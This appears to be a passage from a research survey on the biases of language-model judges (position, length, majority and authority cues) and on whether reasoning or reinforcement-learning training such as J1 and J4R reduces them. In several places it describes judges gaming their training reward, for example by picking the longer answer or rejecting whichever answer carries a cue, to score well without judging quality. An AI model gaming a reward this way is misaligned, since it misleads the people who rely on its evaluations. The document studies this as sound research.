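Claude Haiku 4.5 gave all 15 essays either 3.5 or 7.5, the midpoints of two of the regulation's tiers (2 to 5 and 7 to 8). On the full set of 150 essays it occasionally gave 1.5 or 5.5, which are also midpoints. It seems to have chosen a tier for each essay and then always given the middle of its range. Its written legal analysis was coherent, so the problem was how it used the scale rather than how it read the essays. More varied scores might not have been more accurate, but with only two levels Haiku couldn't distinguish a borderline answer from a clearly weak or clearly good one.

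It is harder to say whether Nano was too strict, because examiner A also gave these essays very low marks. The examiners agreed that the final answers were correct but disagreed about what the missing citation meant for the reasoning. Claude 4.6 Opus, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro all mentioned the relevant section in their explanations of these scores, so they hadn't overlooked it either.

Most of the examiners' disagreement came from three essays. Akarajaradwong and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Across all 15 essays, alpha was 0.36 for the three examiners and 0.77 for Opus, Gemini and GPT-5.4 Pro. Without the three disputed essays, it was 0.73 for the examiners and 0.79 for the models.

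On the disputed essays, 22 of the 26 models averaged scores in or near the range used by examiners B and C, and none consistently scored as low as examiner A. Selecting judges for their agreement with a panel would favour this majority reading even more, because a judge that scored like examiner A would match the panel's average less closely. The evidence comes from three essays with the same omission, so it doesn't show that language models usually agree with most experts.

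The Bar Council doesn't specify how many marks to deduct for a missing citation, so evaluators have no rule to check the judges' scores against and can't simply count Nano's low scores as mistakes. But Nano gave the first essay 5.5 and the third 0.5, which is hard to reconcile because both essays left out the same section and examiner A scored them only one point apart.

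## Judges that reason compared with judges that do not

In the bar exam study, GPT-5.4 Mini described an essay's reasoning as wrong and then gave it a mark meant for good reasoning. A judge's verdict doesn't always follow from the reasons it writes out, but writing them out may help on average. On Reason's account, a judge that works through both answers before choosing should rely less on familiar rules about cues such as length or popularity.

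The same account also gives reason for doubt, because a judge that writes a thousand words before its verdict has more chances both to notice a countersign (a sign that the rule does not apply) and to explain it away.

### What each comparison isolates

Researchers often compare sibling models, which start from the same base but differ in later training. DeepSeek built R1, a reasoning model, and V3, an ordinary chat model, on the same base. It also made a smaller reasoning model, R1-70b, by training Llama 3.3 70B on text generated by R1, so Llama 3.3 is R1-70b's sibling. If a cue misleads R1 less often than V3, R1's chain of thought may be the cause, but so may other differences in the two models' training.

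Some models, such as Qwen3, can answer with or without a chain of thought. Comparing the two modes keeps the model's parameters fixed, so any difference comes from the written reasoning or from settings that change with it. However, this comparison can't show how training affected the model, because both modes share that training.

Suppose an ordinary judge keeps its verdict on 80% of pairs after the evaluator swaps the order of the answers. Its reasoning sibling keeps its verdict on 86% with the chain of thought off and 90% with it on. With reasoning on, the sibling is 10 points more consistent than the ordinary judge, but turning on the chain of thought adds only 4 of those points. The other 6 come from differences in training, so an evaluator who turned reasoning off to save money would keep them.

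Evaluators can also tell a judge to give its verdict without an explanation. For an ordinary model, this removes all the written reasoning. A reasoning model will usually still write its chain of thought, so it loses only the explanation that comes afterwards.

### Majority opinion

*Chain-of-Models* (2026), which has models audit one another's reasoning, cites earlier work as showing that stronger reasoning models amplify judging biases. In *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025) similarly claim that reasoning models tend to be more vulnerable to majority cues, but their own results suggest the opposite.

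The experiments tested five judges on 100 pairs of answers from each of four preference datasets, and on 100 ten-option exam questions in each of four subjects. The majority cue was an added false statement that most people, for example 90%, believed a wrong answer was better. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each judge lost on the preference datasets.

| Dataset | V3 | R1 | Llama 3.3 | R1-70b | GPT-4o |
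|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emerton (varied tasks) | 45 | 36 | 56 | 44 | 11 |
| Orca (academic questions) | 36 | 17 | 32 | 35 | 7 |
| Py (programming) | 30 | 16 | 30 | 12 | 7 |
| Truthy (factual accuracy) | 19 | 13 | 28 | 20 | 4 |
| Average | 32.5 | 20.5 | 36.5 | 27.8 | 7.3 |

R1 lost less accuracy than V3 on every dataset, and R1-70b lost less than Llama on three of the four. With 100 pairs, the 9-point difference between R1 and V3 on Emerton could be due to chance. The average difference of 12 points is less likely to be due to chance, since by a rough calculation it is more than three standard errors from zero.

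Wang and colleagues support their claim with R1's fall from 73% to 37% on Emerton, but V3 fell further on the same pairs, from 70% to 25%. Averaging within each group hides this difference. The three ordinary models lost 25 points on average and the two reasoning models lost 24, but these averages are close only because GPT-4o was much more robust than the other judges. GPT-4o's result also shows that a judge can resist a false majority without a long chain of thought.

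R1 was still badly swayed, and an example of its reasoning suggests how. Two answers said that Captain Corelli had a passion for music and romance. R1 first wrote that they contained the same facts. It then wrote that the 90% majority suggested it was "missing something", compared the answers again, and concluded that the favoured one gave more context. The written reasoning justified the majority's choice instead of giving a reason to ignore it. A single abridged example can't show how often this happens, and a chain of thought may not reflect what determined the verdict.

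### False authorities and irrelevant details

The results on the exam questions are more mixed. When Wang and colleagues added statements such as a Harvard professor's endorsement of a wrong option, accuracy fell.

| Subject | V3 | R1 | Llama 3.3 | R1-70b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27 | 3 | 12 | 19 |
| Chemistry | 31 | 13 | 20 | 2 |
| History | 18 | 17 | 17 | 32 |
| Psychology | 12 | 12 | 6 | 26 |

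R1 held up much better than V3 in mathematics and chemistry, where a model can often calculate the answer. In history and psychology, the two lost about the same. R1 can go wrong when it can't calculate the answer, as it did on a history question about the long-term effects of freeing the Russian serfs. It wrote in its reasoning that most serfs had stayed on the land, which counted against the option a professor had endorsed, but it still chose that option because of the endorsement.

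R1-70b did worse than Llama in three of the four subjects, but its results are hard to trust. Its accuracy on the same mathematics questions with no cue was 37% in one experiment and 57% in another. In psychology, it was about chance level (9%) in one experiment and over 70% in the others. The program may sometimes have failed to extract its answers. Some of the majority results on exam questions also look unreliable, because each reasoning model's figures for history are identical to its figures for psychology.

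On the preference datasets, attaching a false reference to the wrong answer rarely lowered accuracy. On Emerton, it raised R1's accuracy from 68% to 81% and V3's from 54% to 57%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the reference prompts the model to check the answer more carefully. But R1 may simply have avoided answers with such references. Lukassen and colleagues found that newer judges do this.

Irrelevant details affected the reasoning models less. Wang and colleagues added a sentence saying, for example, that answer A "will go hiking this weekend". When the sentence was about the correct answer, accuracy on Emerton fell by 30 points for V3 and 12 for R1, and by 20 for Llama and 4 for R1-70b. In one case, though, R1 wrote several lines about the hike, which a non-reasoning judge probably would not have done. It identified the sentence as unrelated, raised the possibility that the prompt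 contained a mistake, and gave the wrong answer.

### The preference for later answers

Wang and colleagues also report that reasoning models favour the answer that comes last. On the four preference datasets, R1's accuracy was 25, 11, 3 and 5 points higher when the correct answer came second instead of first. R1-70b also favoured the second answer on three of the datasets, but it favoured the first on Orca.

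They propose that the preference for the second answer comes from the structure of the training data. Worked solutions put the reasoning first and the conclusion last, so a model may learn to treat later text as more carefully considered. To test this, they put the phrase "wait, wait, wait... let me think about it" between the two answers, and report that it strengthened the preference. They call the effect superficial reflection bias.

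If this explanation is right, the preference for text after "wait" comes from misapplying a good rule. In a model's own chain of thought, text that follows "wait" often corrects a mistake, so it makes sense to give that text more weight. But when two different systems wrote the answers, the second isn't a correction of the first, and the phrase between them is not evidence about the quality of either.

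The evidence linking reasoning to a preference for the second answer is weak. V3, which isn't a reasoning model, preferred the second answer with differences of 54, 32, 32 and 20 points, and R1's average preference was about a third as large. Wang and colleagues suggest that V3 and R1 share some training data, which could explain why both have the preference but not why V3's is stronger. They don't report a control with a neutral phrase of the same length, so the effect of "wait" could partly come from interrupting the model with any phrase.

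The preference for later answers also depended on the format. On exam questions with ten options, V3 did better when the correct option came first, by 12 points in mathematics and 20 in chemistry. If V3 were applying a general rule that later text is more considered, the result should have been the opposite. R1's accuracy barely changed with the correct option's position in either subject. The preference is therefore better described as a tendency of DeepSeek's models on paired answers, which was weaker in R1.

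### Switching reasoning on and off

Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, ran the same Qwen3 models with and without reasoning, which avoided the differences between sibling models. They used RewardBench, a set of answer pairs in four categories: Chat, Chat Hard (which includes answers designed to mislead), Safety, and Reasoning (mathematics and code). The table shows how often the 4-billion-parameter model kept its verdict after each change to the prompt, averaged over the categories.

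| Change to the prompt | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Answers swapped | 83.4% | 91.3% |
| Rejected answer lengthened | 73.9% | 83.5% |
| 90% of people said to prefer one answer | 86.6% | 91.8% |
| Demographic group of one assistant stated | 87.8% | 93.2% |
| Assistant named as Qwen3, ChatGPT or a human expert | 91.2% | 93.2% |
| Irrelevant sentence about one assistant | 89.2% | 93.8% |

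Reasoning improved every average. But Jayarao and colleagues report no baseline from repeated runs, and they used different sampling settings with and without reasoning, so part of the gain may come from less random variation.

The last row can serve as a rough control, because the added sentence says only that the assistant volunteers at an animal shelter. The control isn't perfect, since the sentence also flatters the assistant. The majority claim changed 2.6 more verdicts per 100 than this irrelevant sentence did with reasoning off, and 2.0 more with reasoning on. Reasoning therefore seems to have helped against majority claims mostly by making verdicts more stable under any edit, and only a little by making judges less swayed by majority claims specifically. Swapping the answers changed 5.8 more verdicts per 100 than the control with reasoning off and 2.5 more with reasoning on, so reasoning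 probably reduced position bias.

On Chat Hard, naming the assistant changed slightly more verdicts with reasoning on, where consistency was 83.7%, than with it off, where it was 85.7%. The difference is small enough to be noise, but it contradicts the paper's statement that reasoning improved robustness in every category.

Reasoning also raised the model's average accuracy from 79.1% to 89.7% while using about 1.8 times as much computation. Adding seven worked examples to the prompt instead raised accuracy by 4.5 points and used about eight times as much. On safety, however, reasoning helped less than either a rubric or three worked examples. The model scored 84.2% with neither reasoning nor a rubric, 87.7% with reasoning, 90.6% with three worked examples and 95.3% with a rubric.

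A likely explanation is that the right verdict on a safety question depends on the developer's policy. A judge can't deduce from the question alone how the developer wants its model to refuse a dangerous request, or how much caution is too much. The rubric stated what a correct refusal should contain and warned against refusing harmless requests. In Reason's terms, the judge needed a better rule, which it couldn't get by thinking more about the individual case. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, couldn't use the rubric, and adding it lowered the model's accuracy on safety from 47.8% to 44.0%.

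### Why tasks with checkable answers gain most

This table shows where the improvement in the position results came from. It gives the share of verdicts in each category that changed when Jayarao and colleagues swapped the answers.

| Category | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| Chat Hard | 27.2% | 20.0% |
| Safety | 11.1% | 6.6% |
| Reasoning (mathematics and code) | 23.6% | 3.6% |

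Average position consistency rose by 7.9 points, about 5 of which came from the mathematics and code category. Reasoning made no difference on ordinary chat, where the judge was already fairly consistent.

This fits the idea that judges default to position when they can't tell which answer is better. Working out a mathematics problem gives the judge a better basis for choosing, so it no longer needs the default. When two answers differ in tone or helpfulness, more reasoning may produce more arguments for both without showing which is better.

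As in the audit of eight judges, some of the gain follows arithmetically from higher accuracy. If a judge sees each pair in both orders and 96% of its verdicts are right, it can change its choice on at most 8% of pairs, even if it favours one position as strongly as before on the problems it cannot solve.

*Reasoning Is Not Free* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern across RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and JudgeBench. For three sizes of Qwen3, reasoning helped most with mathematics and coding, but it had little effect or reduced accuracy on safety and knowledge questions.

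In one mathematics problem, the judge had to know how many times 7 divides 50!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 50. There are seven multiples of 7 up to 50, and 49 contributes an extra factor of 7, so the answer is 7 + 1 = 8. With reasoning off, the judge preferred an answer that undercounted the factors of 7 in 49, because its explanation was more detailed. With reasoning on, it did the calculation and chose the correct answer. The calculation replaced the rule of preferring more detail, as Reason's account would lead us to hope.

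Reasoning was unnecessary for a question about why Mars looks red. One answer said iron oxide and the other said copper oxide, and the judge chose correctly with and without reasoning.

Reasoning made the verdict worse on a medical question about testing a patient's sense of vibration. The judge picked the correct answer with reasoning off, but with it on, the judge reasoned its way to the wrong option and then marked down the answer that disagreed. Zhang and colleagues say that reasoning can hurt by bringing in irrelevant considerations. In this case the judge also seems to have lacked the medical fact, which a longer chain of thought can't supply.

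The same distinction helps explain R1's large advantage on Wang and colleagues' mathematics questions. Without a cue, R1 got 92% to 97% of them right, compared with 54% to 60% for V3. A professor's endorsement has little influence on a model that has already solved the problem. However, the models were answering ten-option exam questions rather than grading answers, so the results may overstate how well R1 would resist a false authority as a judge.

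Checkability may also explain why two findings about length differ. Reasoning made Qwen3 more robust when Jayarao and colleagues lengthened wrong answers, but Soumik found step-by-step reasoning made GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 favour padded answers more. Jayarao and colleagues used questions with verifiable answers, so a judge could reject the long answer by finding its error. With Soumik's padding, a judge had no such error to find and had to recognise that the extra words added nothing.

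### Using reasoning selectively

Because reasoning sometimes hurts, the best policy may be to use it only for some pairs. On Chat Hard, Qwen3-4B judged 22.5% of pairs correctly only with reasoning on, and 4.0% correctly only with it off. Choosing the mode perfectly for each pair would therefore raise accuracy by 4 points over always reasoning, although some of that gain reflects chance differences between runs that no one could predict.

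Zhang and colleagues trained a small program, called a router, to choose between an ordinary judge and a reasoning judge based on the text of the question and answers. The ordinary judge, Llama 3.1 8B, scored 67.3%. The reasoning judge, a version of that model distilled from R1, scored 79.9% but used about four times as many tokens. With the router, the score was 80.9%, using about three times as many tokens as the ordinary judge. Training the router requires labelled examples, and the savings may be smaller on tasks unlike those examples.

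Letting the judge decide when to reason didn't work. When Zhang and colleagues asked Qwen3 whether it needed to reason about a pair, its answer was yes more than 99% of the time at all three sizes. The people Reason studied tended to rely on quick responses even when a problem required slow work. Qwen3 made the opposite error, at least when asked, but neither reliably identified the cases that needed more thought.

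### Removing the explanation

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* tests how much a written explanation contributes. Thirteen judges compared six answers to each of 650 questions, first with an explanation before the verdict and then with an instruction to give only the verdict. For the easy set, the six answers came from models of very different ability. For the hard set, they all came from Gemini 2.5 Flash, so they were closer in quality.

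On the easy set, removing explanations made ten of the thirteen judges less consistent when the answers were swapped. The effect was small for most, but Llama 3.1 8B's flip rate rose from 22.1% to 36.4%. The other three judges became more consistent, including DeepSeek-V3, whose flip rate fell from 15.7% to 12.9%.

On the hard set, removing explanations made seven judges less consistent and six more consistent. Qwen3-30B's flip rate rose from 41.3% to 64.9%, while DeepSeek-V3's fell from 46.7% to 34.9%. The paper suggests that weaker models need explanations and the best models don't. GPT-4o-mini is an exception, since it was one of the least consistent judges on this set with explanations, but its flip rate fell from 50.2% to 41.7% without them.

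These results also complicate the comparison between R1 and V3. The table shows their flip rates for the versions released in 2025.

| | V3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Easy set, with explanation | 15.7% | 11.5% |
| Easy set, verdict only | 12.9% | 14.2% |
| Hard set, with explanation | 46.7% | 39.6% |
| Hard set, verdict only | 34.9% | 41.3% |

R1 was more consistent than V3 when both models explained their verdicts, but less consistent when both gave only a verdict. On the hard set, V3 without an explanation was more consistent than R1 under either prompt. A study using only one of these prompts could have concluded that reasoning helps or that it does not, depending on which prompt it used.

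V3's direct verdicts on the hard set may have been consistent but wrong. Still, writing an explanation can plausibly make a judge less consistent when two answers are almost equally good, because the judge may base its decision on a different consideration each time. The paper has some evidence for this: flips fell by 16.1% when a judge first wrote criteria for each question and then applied the same criteria to every pair. If shifting criteria cause many of the flips, keeping the criteria constant should help more than letting the judge reason differently about each pair.

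### Asking a judge to watch for bias

Wang and colleagues tried three additions to the prompt. The first warned the judge about each cue by name, for example by telling it not to follow the crowd. The second gave five worked examples in which the correct answer went against the cue. The third, a self-reflection instruction, asked the judge to check its reasoning for bias without naming a particular kind. The table shows accuracy on Truthy, where all three were used against the false majority claim.

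| Judge | No cue | Majority claim | Claim and warnings | Claim and self-reflection | Claim and examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 65% | 61% | 72% | 63% | 76% |
| Llama 3.3 | 68% | 40% | 66% | 61% | 80% |
| V3 | 62% | 43% | 72% | 43% | 73% |
| R1-70b | 62% | 42% | 54% | 59% | 64% |
| R1 | 63% | 50% | 68% | 57% | 75% |

The worked examples look best, but they did more than remove the bias, since all five judges were more accurate with them than with no majority claim. The false majority always favoured the wrong answer, and there were only two answers, so a judge could improve its score by rejecting whatever the majority supported. That would be a new bad rule, because it would fail whenever the majority was right. Wang and colleagues didn't test the additions with the majority on the correct side.

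On the chemistry questions, rejecting one of ten options doesn't reveal the answer, and the examples mostly stopped helping. Accuracy stayed the same or fell for four of the five judges. Llama's rose from 43% to 81%, but it had scored only 35% without a majority claim, so that result may be an error. The warnings slightly lowered average accuracy here.

Self-reflection was more useful on chemistry, raising average accuracy by 8 points against majority claims and by 16 against false authorities. It did almost nothing against false references on Truthy, but these had done little harm there. Because self-reflection doesn't name a cue, it is also less likely to make the judge adopt an opposite rule about that cue.

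Wang and colleagues say that self-reflection works better for reasoning models, but their figures don't support this. Averaged over the four tests with majority and authority cues, self-reflection raised accuracy by 16.3 points for Llama and 11.3 for its reasoning counterpart, and by 5.5 points for V3 and 6.3 for R1. A model that already writes a long chain of thought may gain little from an instruction to reflect. R1 also had less room to improve on chemistry, where it was already accurate.

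None of the additions changed average accuracy against position bias by more than 5 points, and worked examples tended to lower it. Judging in both orders is still the better remedy.

### Frontier models in 2026

The most careful tests of turning reasoning on and off used small Qwen3 models, and the main comparison between related reasoning and non-reasoning models used models from 2024 and early 2025. Evidence on newer models is indirect.

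Several of the judges that Norman and colleagues ran with built-in reasoning off still showed almost no overall position preference. Kimi K2.5, for example, matched Claude Opus 4.6's bias of 0.004. None of the 21 judges had a length bias above 0.010 on MT-Bench, but the researchers caution that they used only one prompt and one way of measuring length. These biases were so small that reasoning could hardly have reduced them. A chain of thought at the time of the verdict can't explain why the judges with reasoning off were robust, although earlier training to reason may have contributed.

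In the October 2026 tests by Lukassen and colleagues, the two current judges that reasoned briefly, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, had similar results to the other three. None of the five met the criterion for position bias, and all five were biased against better answers that contained padding. The judges are different models from different companies, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning.

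*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) compared large recent models with reasoning on and off, though on moral dilemmas instead of pairs of answers. Turning on reasoning changed 9% of verdicts for Qwen3.5-397B, 8% for DeepSeek-V3.1, 6% for GPT-5.5 and 1% for Claude and Gemini. In all five model families, it changed the ethical theory the model gave as justification more often than it changed the verdict. For GPT-5.5, the stated theory changed in 11% of cases.

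If answer judging works similarly, reasoning would change few of the best models' verdicts, and an evaluator who read only the explanations would overestimate its effect. But moral dilemmas have no answer to calculate, and in the other studies reasoning helped least on tasks of that kind. A direct test would run current frontier judges with and without reasoning on mathematics, code and open-ended answers, add each cue to the better and the worse answer in turn, and repeat the unchanged prompts to measure noise.

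## Training judges to reason

Developers trained the reasoning models in these comparisons for general use, not specifically to compare answers. Since 2025, researchers have also trained judges to reason about verdicts, usually by reinforcement learning, which lets them reward anything a program can check. A program can easily check whether a verdict is correct when the better answer is known, and whether it stays the same when the answers are reordered. But to check whether the judge was swayed by length or by a claim that most people prefer one answer, someone has to build a test for that cue.

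### How J1 learns to judge

*J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a training method developed at Meta and the judges built with it from Llama and Qwen models.

They start with about 22,000 synthetic pairs of answers, some to mathematics problems and others to general requests, in which the better answer is known. For a general request, a language model writes a slightly different request and answers it well, and that answer becomes the worse answer to the original. Zeng and colleagues built many of LLMBar's misleading pairs in a similar way, so the data alone should train a judge to check whether an answer fits the instruction.

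J1 trains a judge on pairs of responses, with each pair shown in both orders. The judge answers each prompt five times, each time writing its reasoning and then its verdict. A correct verdict earns a reward of 1. One version of J1 adds a consistency reward, which depends on the judge's verdicts in both orders.

The training algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). It compares each output with the others for the same prompt:

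advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If three of five verdicts are correct, the average reward is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.49. Each correct output then has an advantage of about +0.82, and each wrong one has an advantage of about −1.22. GRPO makes every token of the correct outputs more likely and every token of the wrong ones less likely, while limiting how much the model can change in one step. The reasoning has no reward of its own, so GRPO reinforces any reasoning that precedes a correct verdict.

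After training, J1's judges often list criteria, draft a reference answer and recheck their initial verdict. A person trying to catch a verdict triggered by surface features would do much the same.

### What the consistency reward changes

The table shows results for the 8-billion-parameter J1 on PPE Correctness, a set of several thousand answer pairs in which one answer is objectively correct. The last two columns are calculated from the published accuracies for each answer order.

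| Judge | Average accuracy | Right in both orders | Right in one order only | Right in neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before training | 54.4% | 30.2% | 48.4% | 21.4% |
| J1, each pair in one order | 58.0% | 38.3% | 39.3% | 22.4% |
| J1, each pair in both orders | 58.8% | 39.1% | 39.4% | 21.5% |
| J1, with consistency reward | 58.3% | 43.9% | 28.8% | 27.3% |

Adding the consistency reward to training on both answer orders cut the share of pairs that J1 judged correctly in only one order by 10.6 points. The share it judged correctly in both orders rose by 4.8 points, and the share it judged correctly in neither rose by 5.8. Its verdicts changed less often with answer order, but its average accuracy fell by half a point.

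The reward looks better on JudgeBench, where the share of pairs judged correctly in both orders rose from 42.0% to 45.4%, while the share judged correctly in neither rose from 27.5% to 28.5%. But JudgeBench has only 350 pairs, so these changes amount to about 12 and about four pairs, respectively.

GRPO's formula may explain why showing both orders had so little effect by itself. Suppose a judge always picks the first answer. When the better answer comes first, all five outputs get a reward of 1, and when it comes second, all five get 0. Within each group of five, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the judge learns nothing from the pair unless the training links the two orders.

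Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *J4R*, modify GRPO to link the two orders of each answer pair. They compare each output's reward with the average for its own order and with the average across both orders, then add the two differences. Their starting 7-billion-parameter judge was right in both orders on 49.1% of JudgeBench pairs. Ordinary GRPO raised this to 52.0% with one order per pair and 51.7% with both orders as separate prompts, while the linked version raised it to 56.9%. Using only the average across both orders gave no gain, so the method needs both comparisons.

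Compared with one order per pair, separate prompts had raised position consistency from 73.4% to 77.7% but had not raised the share of correct pairs. On a larger test of 1,483 pairs, even the linked version raised the share judged wrong in both orders from 30.9% to 35.5%, while the share judged right in both rose from 37.7% to 45.0%.

### How a judge can earn consistency

A judge that can't tell which answer is better can still become consistent by following a cue that doesn't depend on the order of the answers. The table gives an invented example with 100 pairs, each judged in both orders. The longer answer is better in 60 of the pairs.

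| Habit | Correct verdicts out of 200 | Pairs with the same answer in both orders | Pairs correct in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the first answer | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Guess each time | 100 | 50 | 25 |
| Pick the longer answer | 120 | 100 | 60 |

Rewarding a judge only for giving the same verdict in both orders would reinforce any stable preference, right or wrong. A stricter reward, given only when both verdicts are correct, still favours picking the longer answer over guessing. Even if length were unrelated to quality, picking the longer answer would be right in both orders on 50 of 100 pairs, compared with 25 for guessing. Penalising position bias can therefore strengthen another strong but wrong rule, unless the longer answer is often the worse one in the training data.

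The extra stable errors in J1 and J4R fit this account, but they don't show which cue, if any, the judges adopted. The judges could also be following false beliefs about the subject matter.

### Scoring answers one at a time

A pointwise judge scores each answer separately, so it can't prefer an answer for coming first. Whitehouse and colleagues trained one on the same pairs, rewarding it when it gave the better answer the higher score. The training used no correct scores for individual answers.

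On PPE Correctness, the pointwise 8-billion-parameter J1 scored the better answer higher on 53.8% of pairs, scored the worse answer higher on 36.8%, and gave equal scores on 9.4%. The pairwise version with the consistency reward was right in both orders on 43.9%. The ten-point difference comes mostly from pairs where the pairwise judge's verdict changed with the order of the answers and the pointwise judge gave a definite one. If a tie counts as half correct, the pointwise judge scores 58.5%, almost the same as the pairwise judge's average accuracy of 58.3%.

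On JudgeBench, the pointwise judge scored higher by the same calculation, 61.7% against 58.5%. A 32-billion-parameter J1 trained on both formats scored about 76% on PPE Correctness in either. Developers who need a stable score for each answer have good reason to choose the pointwise format, but it does nothing to stop a judge from rewarding length.

### What reasoning adds and what the data add

Training a judge exposes it to thousands of labelled pairs, lengthens its reasoning, and gives it practice in reaching verdicts. Comparing the trained judge with other models from the same base helps to separate the effects of these changes. The table gives J1's results on RM-Bench and on JudgeBench in both orders.

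| Judge | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69.5% | 48.6% |
| Same model, trained on R1's reasoning | 80.8% | 46.0% |
| J1-Llama-70B | 82.7% | 60.0% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | 88.1% | 70.8% |
| J1-Qwen-32B | 90.3% | 71.4% |

General training in reasoning accounted for most of Llama's improvement on RM-Bench but none of it on JudgeBench, where the improvement came from training as a judge. Qwen3-32B could already reason, and J1's training added only about two points on RM-Bench and less than one on JudgeBench.

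The RM-Bench scores are averages over its Easy, Normal and Hard levels, so they show little about performance on Hard, where the wrong answer has the more impressive style. Since Easy and Normal scores can't exceed 100%, an average of 90.3% implies at least 70.9% on Hard. For J1-Llama-70B, the same calculation gives a minimum of 48.1%, barely above the best reward model's Hard score in 2024. J1-Llama-70B's actual Hard score is probably much higher, but the average doesn't show how much of its improvement came from being less influenced by style.

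Whitehouse and colleagues also trained an ordinary reward model, which doesn't write out its reasoning, from the same 8-billion-parameter base model and data as J1. It scored 82.6% on RewardBench, compared with 85.7% for J1 and 69.5% for the base model acting as a judge without this training. Most of J1's gain on this benchmark seems to have come from the data.

The paper reports its largest improvement from reasoning on RM-Bench, where accuracy rose from 51.1% to 58.5%. But this table's RM-Bench and JudgeBench labels appear to be swapped, because it lists J1's score on JudgeBench as 73.4%, which the other tables give as the same model's score on RM-Bench. If so, the large gain was on JudgeBench, and the reward model without reasoning did slightly better than J1 on RM-Bench (74.0% against 73.4%). Reasoning would then have helped with hard questions of fact and logic, but would not have made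 the model any more resistant to style than the training data alone had made it.

The training method also matters. When J4R trained its judge on the same pairs to imitate a larger model's written verdicts, the share of JudgeBench pairs it judged correctly in both orders fell from 49.1% to 42.9%. Reinforcement learning raised that share, but the finished judge's accuracy on a test of helpfulness and safety fell from 83.3% to 77.8%.

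Results for other reasoning-trained judges are similar. *JudgeLRM* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning beat imitation for a 7-billion-parameter judge. The gains tended to be larger in categories that needed more reasoning, but the correlation was weak (0.20). *RM-R1* (2025) finds that its reward model needed sorting of tasks by type, imitation of good reasoning, and reinforcement learning. In J4R's tests, the 32-billion-parameter RM-R1 was right in both response orders on 54.3% of JudgeBench pairs. It scored slightly below the 7-billion-parameter J4R while writing more than six times as much.

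Writing out a judgment does not generally make a reward model more stable. *RMGAP* (2026) tested 24 reward models on answers in controlled styles and found that those returning only a number best combined accuracy with consistency.

### A detector that reviews the verdict

Developers can't retrain a commercial judge if they don't have its parameters. In *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge*, Yang, Bao and colleagues (2025) instead train a second model to look for bias in the judge's verdicts.

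The detector receives the question and answers, the judge's verdict, the judge's name, and definitions of four biases: length, position, majority opinion and emotional tone. It returns a written analysis and a yes-or-no label. If the label is "yes", the judge receives the analysis and decides again. The cycle repeats until the detector returns "no", up to a set limit.

To train the detector, the researchers had a stronger reasoning model analyse verdicts and kept about 1,670 analyses whose labels were correct. They counted a verdict as biased if the judge was right without the cue and wrong with it. This is close to the test for a rule-based mistake.

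The table shows the average gain across eight judges with an 8-billion-parameter detector. For GPT-4o, it also compares the label alone with the full analysis. The figures are accuracy, except for position, where they are the share of pairs judged correctly in both orders.

| Bias | Average gain, eight judges | GPT-4o alone | With label only | With full analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 37.2 points | 71.6% | 76.4% | 91.2% |
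| Position | 7.2 points | 54.4% | 56.6% | 61.0% |
| Majority opinion | 9.9 points | 51.8% | 53.6% | 59.0% |
| Emotional tone | 8.5 points | 82.4% | 83.2% | 85.2% |

The analysis helped far more than the label, so GPT-4o needed a description of what was wrong as well as a warning that something was. The analysis may also have helped by supplying knowledge. The length test used school mathematics problems and compared a correct final answer, with no working, to a longer wrong solution. If the detector can solve the problem, its analysis can identify the right answer for the judge.

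Llama 3.1 8B's results are suspicious for this reason. With the detector, it chose the correct answer on 92.0% of pairs when that answer was shown without its working. It was right on both this version and the original, which included the working, on only 44.0% of pairs, so its accuracy on the originals was at most 52%. Removing the working from a correct answer shouldn't make a judge so much more accurate. Either the detector was solving the problems, or it was steering the judge away from the longer answer.

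In every test except those for position, the cue favored the wrong answer, so a detector could have scored well by always choosing the answer the cue didn't favor. The same was true of the worked examples in Wang and colleagues' prompts. Yang and colleagues noticed a version of this problem in detectors trained on labels alone, which learned to treat the shorter answer as correct. They present written analyses as the remedy, and these carried over to factual questions, where one judge's accuracy rose from 71.2% to 79.6%. Tests in which the longer or more popular answer is right would show whether the detector had learned to discount the cue or to choose against it.

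### Biases outside the reward

J1's training prompt includes an instruction to ignore length and the assistants' names, but its reward doesn't measure whether the judge follows that instruction. The correctness reward discourages a preference for longer responses only on pairs where that preference leads to the wrong verdict. *FairJudge* (2026) targets length and formatting biases as well as order bias in training, and uses consistency rewards in the final stage.

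Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, go further, covering twelve biases. They separate bias from errors caused by weak knowledge or reasoning, much as Reason separates rule-based from knowledge-based mistakes. For training, they generate worse answers that contain the cues. They report that reinforcement learning on these answers reduces bias while largely preserving general accuracy. However, if the cue always appears in the worse answer, a judge could again do well by rejecting whichever answer contains it.

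In *Making Bias Non-Predictive*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) avoid that by making a claimed majority support the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half. Following the majority to a wrong answer lowers the reward, and agreeing with it when it is right earns no bonus. They trained Qwen3-4B this way on two-option exam questions, with majority claims as the only cue. The table shows its accuracy on 246 validation questions when each cue favoured the right answer and when it favoured the wrong one. For position, the two figures show accuracy when the right answer came first and when it came second.

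| Cue | Before training: right / wrong | Gap | After training: right / wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority claim | 71.3% / 63.3% | 8.0 | 78.3% / 68.7% | 9.6 |
| Authority | 69.5% / 60.5% | 9.0 | 89.4% / 74.0% | 15.4 |
| Distraction | 78.8% / 45.9% | 32.9 | 81.7% / 73.9% | 7.8 |
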